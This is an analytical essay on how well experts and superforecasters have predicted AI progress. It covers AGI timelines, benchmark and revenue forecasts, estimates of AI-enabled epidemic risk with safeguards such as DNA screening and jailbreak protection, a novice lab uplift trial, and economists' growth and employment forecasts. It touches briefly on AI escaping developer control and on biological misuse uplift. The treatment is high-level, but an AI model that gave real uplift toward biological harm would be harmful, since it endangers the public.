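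In the panel's overall forecast, the chance of reaching the milestone rises by 20 percentage points over the 11 years from 2039 to 2050. If a response started now would be ready by 2039, each year of delay adds a little under 2 points to the risk of being unprepared. The same calculation using Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gives nearly 9 points. The two forecasts concern different milestones, but a planner who trusts the panel would see about a fifth as much harm in each year of delay as one who trusts Kokotajlo.

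The definition suits some risks better than others. AI that outperformed every professional but cost six times as much as they do would not count, and neither would a system that its developer kept to itself. Both exclusions make sense for someone worried about job losses, because employers need AI they can afford to buy. But a system that nobody sells could still escape its developer's control, so for that risk the panel's dates may be too late. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard of performance is higher, though perhaps on fewer tasks.

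The panel had also raised its estimate of AI's impact since its first survey. Both times, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

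### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about future progress four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A government planning for mass unemployment would expect it within the careers of people now starting work if it used the first date, but could leave the problem to later generations if it used the second.

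Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. That could account for some of the gap, but 69 years is a long time to leave superior machines unused. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, makes the same objection and adds that the machines would be doing AI research themselves for most of that time. Perhaps respondents expected people to bar AI from some jobs, but it seems at least as likely that many of them didn't check their two answers against each other.

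Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The three-year difference between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is small by comparison. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform humans at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation.

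The survey's single dates also depend on analysts' decisions. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50% chance by 2060. Analysts then fit a curve to each researcher's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher thought AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, some 28 years earlier, although formally validating the result could take several years. Large surveys also take a long time to publish.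 In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

### Which groups were too slow

Todd, who is on LEAP, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines the outcomes Todd gives with figures from the institute's reports.

| Forecast | Forecasters | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030 | Median LEAP expert (the public's median was 50%) | 94% by September 2026 |
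| 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030 | Median LEAP expert | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert and superforecaster | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
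| AI assistance with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they predicted a development in six months, a better forecast would have been six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI beat a year early, and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also made the common mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10%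 to 20%.

Some of these misses are less significant than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the programming result, and a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 hard problems. The winning model solved five of them.

Early tallies, including Todd's comparison, are also biased toward finding that forecasts were too low. AI can exceed a score forecast for 2030 as early as 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. The forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and the one in the table was also too low, though by less.

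The panel's forecasts for later years look slow for another reason. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the 80% time horizon for software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, more than doubling in about eight months. But the median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two forecasts are consistent only if each doubling then takes around three years. Many of the experts had probably answered before seeing METR's new measurement of just over three hours, which came out three days before the survey closed, though a few may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown.

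Forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly early in their careers, whom the AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of open-ended machine learning problems. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and too high for a software repair test (88%, against 81%).

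These forecasters were much worse at predicting what would happen outside the benchmarks:

- They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion.
- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year. It did, mainly because AI had become better at helping novices, an ability that specialists forecasting AI-enabled epidemics had also underestimated.
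- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.6%.

A 30% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, so the second result is weaker evidence of error than the first. Still, a safety team that relied on these forecasts would have had less time than it expected to prepare for biological misuse, and politicians would have felt less public pressure to act.

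Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Its fictional leading AI company, the largest in the scenario, was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) show that the size of the gap depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Their early estimate, that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged the measurable predictions by category. Averaging them individually gave 75%.

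### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four measures, and domain experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

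Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

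Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. For AI, forecasts that assumed no change would have been badly wrong. Extending the trend works better, but as Todd found, a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend.

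### Jobs and GDP

In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. They were right, as AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026.

Many people who expected rapid AI progress made the same forecast, so this supports the sceptics less than it might seem to. Forecasts for later years will provide a better test. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

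According to Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, one reason AI could beat forecasts on tests without transforming the economy is that real work is messier. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, planners should be wary of moving up a forecast of mass unemployment because AI beat expectations on benchmarks.

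Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers pay for AI only if they expect to benefit from it. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of US GDP, so AI companies could double their revenue a few more times before economists could easily see the effect in national statistics.

### From two years to twenty-five

Forecasters generally do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. Events mostly happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

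It is unclear how much of this skill carries over to unusual questions. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open problem how quickly the systems' accuracy falls on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. The same problem applies to human forecasts such as LEAP's date for AGI, which is both conditional and decades away.

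The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the institute compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their views about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test, since luck strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions and could hide a real relationship. But the result doesn't support adopting the long-term views of whoever did best in the short term. Epoch AI's review similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

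One explanation is that forecasters can agree about benchmark results but disagree about what the results imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, partly because benchmark scores may be a poor guide to progress towards it. Fast benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence against his view, and stronger evidence against the view that AGI will come late because benchmark progress will be slow.

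A planner might still want to correct LEAP's conditional median of 2050 because its experts have underestimated the pace of progress. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to take over five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. If the experts misjudged the pace of all AI progress by the same factor of five, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become about five, and the median moves to 2031. If AI instead made a one-off jump of four years, the median moves only to 2046. Even this smaller correction may count some recent progress twice, because the experts already knew about some of it when they chose 2050. Their record is a reason to move the date earlier, but how much earlier depends almost entirely on which explanation the planner believes.

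Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to correct in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Amodei. The experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on mathematics tests, but this does not show that they are wrong about extinction, because a person can expect very capable AI and also expect people to keep it under control.

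More questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the best short-term forecasters are also accurate over eight years. If the AI Futures Project's current forecast is right, those answers will come too late to help anyone prepare for AI that outperforms top experts.

### What a median can hide

Taking the median of a group's forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the tournament, the median beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation because people's errors partly cancelled out. But a median can be a poor guide for planning if a minority expects something very harmful to happen soon.

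In an invented example, 30 of 100 experts think there is a 50% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive by 2030, and the other 70 think the chance is 2%. The median forecast is 2%, but the average is 16.4%. If being prepared would prevent $100 billion of damage, the expected benefit is $2 billion using the median and $16.4 billion using the average. A $10 billion programme therefore looks worthwhile only if the planner uses the average. The average is the better choice if the planner has no reason to trust one group over the other. The median would stay at 2% even if the 30 worried experts became certain that the capability would arrive by 2030.

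LEAP's experts often disagree widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. The median was 60%. On the hard programming problems, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The optimists look closer to the truth so far, but a report of only the median would have left out their view.

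The 2039 figure for AGI is easy to misread for the same reason. It is the year by which the median expert sees a 25% chance of AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Readers could mistake it for the date that the most worried quarter of experts would give, which could be much earlier.

A middle date can also be a poor basis for planning when experts disagree widely. If half of a panel expects AGI in 2030 and the other half in 2070, a planner might aim to have safeguards ready by 2050. The safeguards would be 20 years late if the first group is right and 20 years early if the second is. Murphy and colleagues address this with pooled distributions, which combine each expert's whole range of forecasts and so keep the early and late groups visible. A pooled distribution for AGI could show a planner the chance of arrival within the next five years, which would help in deciding whether a quick,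 cheap safeguard is worth having now.

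## Biological weapons: the 2025 forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

A planner who knows when AI will reach some level of ability still has to estimate how much harm will follow and how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent. In a 2025 study of biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about all three. The harm in question was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

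The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or roughly one such epidemic every 330 years. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5%, or one epidemic every 67 years, in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

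For the questions about safeguards, the experts started from a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They then supposed that two safeguards were in place:

- The most capable models are closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download them, and have protections against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

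| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should therefore be compared with 1.25%, not with 1.5% as TIME implied in its article on the study.

### A date that was wrong by more than five years

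The institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, and most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. They did not know that Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, was already testing AI systems for this ability at SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test. In April 2025, SecureBio's results showed that OpenAI's model o3 had reached the virologists' level. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained another of the 13 abilities, answering long written questions about biological threats well.

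The study's design limits the damage from such a mistake. A single forecast of epidemic risk mixes the chance that AI gains an ability with the danger if it does:

overall risk = p × (risk with the ability) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

Here p is the chance that AI gains the ability in time. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 put p at 10%, and the risk at 1.5% with the ability and 0.17% without it (the 10% and 0.17% are invented). The overall risk is then about 0.3%. When o3 passes the test, p becomes 100% and the forecast rises to 1.5%. The forecaster was badly wrong about the date but only has to change p, whereas someone who had given only the overall 0.3% would have to estimate the risk again.

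Forecasters do not seem to have made this update. The institute later surveyed 77 other people for a study that it began discussing in August 2025, months after o3's result became public. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. If anything, the forecast should have been higher than before, because this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

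The two surveys had mostly or entirely different participants, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind. The 1.5% may not have carried over because participants in the first survey thought AI was many years from matching the virologists. When asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, they may have pictured AI that was far ahead of expectations in every respect and given 1.5% as their forecast for that world. Then o3 matched the virologists without being that capable in general. A conditional forecast shows what people would expect if they learned that something had happened, which is different from how much harm it would cause.

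### Five years with and without safeguards

We can use the influenza figures to estimate how much the safeguards would reduce the risk over five years. The experts forecast the risk only for 2028, so we assume it is the same every year. At 1.25% a year, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic for five years is 0.9875^5, or 93.9%. With both safeguards, the risk is 0.4% a year and the chance of avoiding one is 0.996^5, or 98.0%.

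| When both safeguards start | Chance of at least one such epidemic in five years |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 6.1% |
| After two years | 3.6% |
| Immediately | 2.0% |

Immediate safeguards reduce the risk by about 4.1 percentage points over the five years. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that prevents 4,100 expected deaths, or about 820 a year. This is a minimum, because the forecasts cover only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people.

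A separate risk model suggests that the true figure could be much larger. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, estimates with high uncertainty that there would be about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year if AI raised the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The safeguards in the institute's study also reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 points, so if epidemics were that deadly, each year of delay would lead to about 12,000 extra expected deaths. The two 0.85 figures match partly by chance, and the sources are not fully independent, since the institute helped run a survey for the GovAI paper.

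These estimates assume that AI can already help half of non-experts make the virus, which nobody has shown. If there is only a 10% chance that it can, the expected deaths from a year's delay fall to 85 with the minimum toll, or 1,200 with the larger one. These figures leave out any benefit from the safeguards if AI lacks the ability. DNA screening, for example, also works against attackers who don't use AI.

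### From a written test to a laboratory

People can know how to fix an experiment without being able to carry it out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, therefore describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to complete an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, December 2024) had already argued that determining whether AI increases biological risk takes both a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust way to test that theory.

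*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

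With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. But the organisers supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so even the people who succeeded did not show they could complete a whole project alone.

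The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters, who had predicted it in advance:

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on the written test, but they then overestimated its performance in the laboratory. A planner who responded to the first error by moving every date for biological risk earlier would have made the laboratory overestimate worse.

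After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked how future trial results would affect the estimates, and the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The earlier study's forecast was very close, at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, although the trial's tasks are easier. So the two panels roughly agree about the danger if AI gives novices practical skill, and the 1.5% forecast conditional on a test score looks less reliable.

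The forecasters expected practical skill to improve slowly, with 7% of people with AI succeeding if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. There is already some reason to think these figures are too low. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' conversations with the AI models, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was therefore bad advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence. Better advice should help novices, but finding out how much will require another trial with newer models.

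AI already helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or completed biology programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests tasks that need both biology and software skills, the leading models matched or beat human experts on their own, without a novice using them.

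### Estimating something that almost never happens

Individual forecasts varied widely around the median of 0.3%. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, or at most one epidemic every 20,000 years, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, or at least one a century. The estimates moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have converged because they learned something, or because they didn't want to be outliers.

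These forecasts are hard to check against history because biological attacks have been rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that fewer than a couple of dozen have ever occurred. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

Waiting for more data would not help much either. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though one risk is five times the other. Planners will have to act on estimates they can't verify. Laboratory trials are valuable because they test at least one part of the estimate within months.

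### What the companies found

AI companies became more cautious in their safety reports during 2025. In December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied the stricter protections tied to one of its capability thresholds, but said it was unsure how help measured in tests translates to the real world. Google and Anthropic had also asked experts to try to get dangerous assistance from their models. Transformer reports that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with vague answers, flattery and poor strategic judgement.

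Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. If they are right, the 2025 trial's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the trial studied novices. A skilled person needs less help, can spot a model's mistakes and knows what to ask next. But few skilled people seem to want to carry out an attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks have remained extremely rare.

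In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The company blocked this work voluntarily (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases show that trained scientists do ask chatbots such questions. They are weaker evidence that the scientists meant harm, because research on defending against a disease can look much like research on spreading it.

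### The safeguards the experts assumed

The 0.4% forecast depends on both safeguards being in place, and so far neither fully is. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can use and adapt openly released models in private, where no company's filters apply. A company that makes its own model safer still can't stop other developers from releasing theirs openly.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, the same month that SecureBio published o3's result. President Trump cancelled it and ordered a broader version, but the deadline passed with no new rules issued. Screening was still not compulsory for any American buyer or supplier in February 2026, when two senators introduced a bill to require it.

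Even the cancelled order would have taken 18 months to come into force. Anyone who believed the experts' forecast of after 2030 could have accepted that delay, and several more like it, and still expected the rule to take effect before AI matched the virologists. In fact, AI would have matched them in the month the rule began. But the case for screening depended little on when that happened. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. A country that had screened DNA orders since 2023 would have been safer from ordinary attackers even if AI had taken until 2040 to pass the test.

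## Jobs: the 2026 survey of economists on AI and work

In the biological weapons study, experts forecast the harm that would follow if AI gained a particular ability. A 2026 survey used the same method for economic growth and employment. Its questions make it possible to tell whether experts disagree more about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 research AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and few of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists'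 answers to correct for experience and location changed the main results little.

They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
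- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how many businesses use it, so respondents had to judge how quickly it would spread.

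On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their combined figure for moderate or rapid progress was 61.4%, compared with 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

### Much better AI, a similar economy

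Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but expect the economy to change much less. The table gives their median forecasts. The *labour force participation rate* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% in early 2026.

| | Current expectations | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
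| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75% | 80% |

Most government and private forecasters expect growth of about 2% a year for the rest of the decade, so 2.5% is a little optimistic. But even 3.5% would be slower than the American boom of 1951–1973, when growth averaged just over 4%. The unemployment forecast is far below the 10–20% that Dario Amodei has warned of. AI experts expect 8% unemployment in 2050 if progress is rapid.

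Some of the fall in participation is due to the ageing population, not AI. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050. The difference is 4.2 percentage points. Among 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs.

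Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned the ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none has done so before. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on the historical data displayed prominently in the survey, which could have made their forecasts more cautious.

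The forecasts behind the medians were also very uncertain. The typical economist's 80% interval for participation in 2050, assuming rapid progress, ran from 45.5% to 61%. Combining all the economists' forecasts for this scenario gives about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%. At today's population, that would mean at least 45 million fewer people in the labour force than now.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

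*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh assume in their main AGI scenario that machines will take over all tasks within 20 years, and their model gives growth of about 18% a year.

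The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, economists who agreed about what AI will be able to do would mostly agree about its effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast the economy in the same scenarios, and concluded the opposite.

They used a *variance decomposition*, which splits the total spread of a set of forecasts into parts with different causes:

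1. Each expert gives the chance of rapid progress, a range of outcomes overall, and a range assuming rapid progress. From these, the researchers work out what the expert must expect if progress is slower, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one.
2. The researchers pool everyone's forecasts and calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
3. They divide the variance into a part between scenarios and a part within them. The part between scenarios exists because average growth depends on how fast AI improves. The part within scenarios would remain even if everyone knew how fast AI was going to improve.
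4. They divide each part again, into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

In an invented example, two economists both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slower. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%. Each forecast is 0.4 points from their average of 2.6%, so the variance that comes from disagreeing about AI is 0.4², or 0.16.

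Another two economists both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If it happens, one expects 3% growth and the other 5%. Each forecast is one point from their average of 4%, so the variance is 1. They disagree only in the rapid scenario, which has a 30% chance, so their disagreement about the economy contributes 0.3 times 1, or 0.3.

All four forecasters are also unsure of their own forecasts. Suppose each has a standard deviation of one point in either scenario, which adds 1 to each pair's variance. They also don't know which scenario will happen. Growth is on average two points higher with rapid progress, so a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability of p has an additional variance of p × (1 − p) × 2². This additional variance averages 0.68 for the pair who disagree about AI and 0.84 for the pair who disagree about the economy.

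The table turns these numbers into shares of each pair's total and compares them with the real economists' forecasts.

| Source of variance | Invented pair who disagree about AI | Invented pair who disagree about the economy | Real forecasts of growth, 2030 | Real forecasts of participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement about whether progress will be rapid | 9% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
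| Disagreement about outcomes in a given scenario | 0% | 14% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about the scenario | 37% | 39% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about outcomes in a given scenario | 54% | 47% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

In the real growth forecasts, disagreement about outcomes is about 50 times as large as disagreement about whether progress will be rapid. The largest part of the uncertainty is within individual forecasts, because most economists are very unsure what would happen to growth even when they take AI's abilities as given.

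The method slightly exaggerates this result. It treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts any disagreement over which is more likely as a disagreement about the economy. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But they expect growth of 2.0% by 2030 if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate, so this disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts. A rough calculation suggests that it explains only about a tenth of the 16.1%.

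The 2050 forecasts have a more serious problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030. One economist might expect AI to surpass people in 2032, while another expects it never to do so. Both would give the rapid scenario a low probability. If they disagreed about participation in 2050 because of their different AI timelines, the method would treat this as a disagreement about the economy. Most of the disagreement about participation in 2050 arises in the slower scenarios, which leave room for AI to speed up later. The 2030 figures are therefore better evidence against Cunningham's view.

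Cunningham could still be right about people who expect AI to have larger effects. The variance from disagreement about the speed of AI progress increases with the square of the gap in expected growth between scenarios, and for these economists that gap is only about one percentage point. If they all expected rapid progress to add 16 points, bringing growth to Korinek and Suh's 18%, the same disagreement about speed would contribute about 250 times as much variance, much more than their present disagreement about outcomes does.

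However, that comparison also reveals a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario and Korinek and Suh's model both involve AI that can do most human work, yet forecast growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 18% in the model. This is partly because Korinek and Suh assume machines take over the tasks, whereas the rapid scenario assumes only that they could. One of the main disagreements among economists is how quickly machines would take over work once they could do it.

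### Would an agreed timeline settle economic policy?

The survey suggests that knowing when very capable AI will arrive would help governments choose the right economic policy less than expected. Learning for certain whether AI progress would be rapid by 2030 would, on average, remove only about 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for that year. If economists learned that progress would be rapid, they would become less certain about growth, and the standard deviation would rise by a third, from 1.5 points to 2.0.

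The economists' central forecasts wouldn't move far either. Suppose they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, closer to the AI Futures Project's November forecast. If we treat the medians as averages, expected participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to about 57%, and growth would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, the participation forecast would fall only to 55%, a small change compared with the typical economist's 80% interval in that scenario, which is more than 15 points wide.

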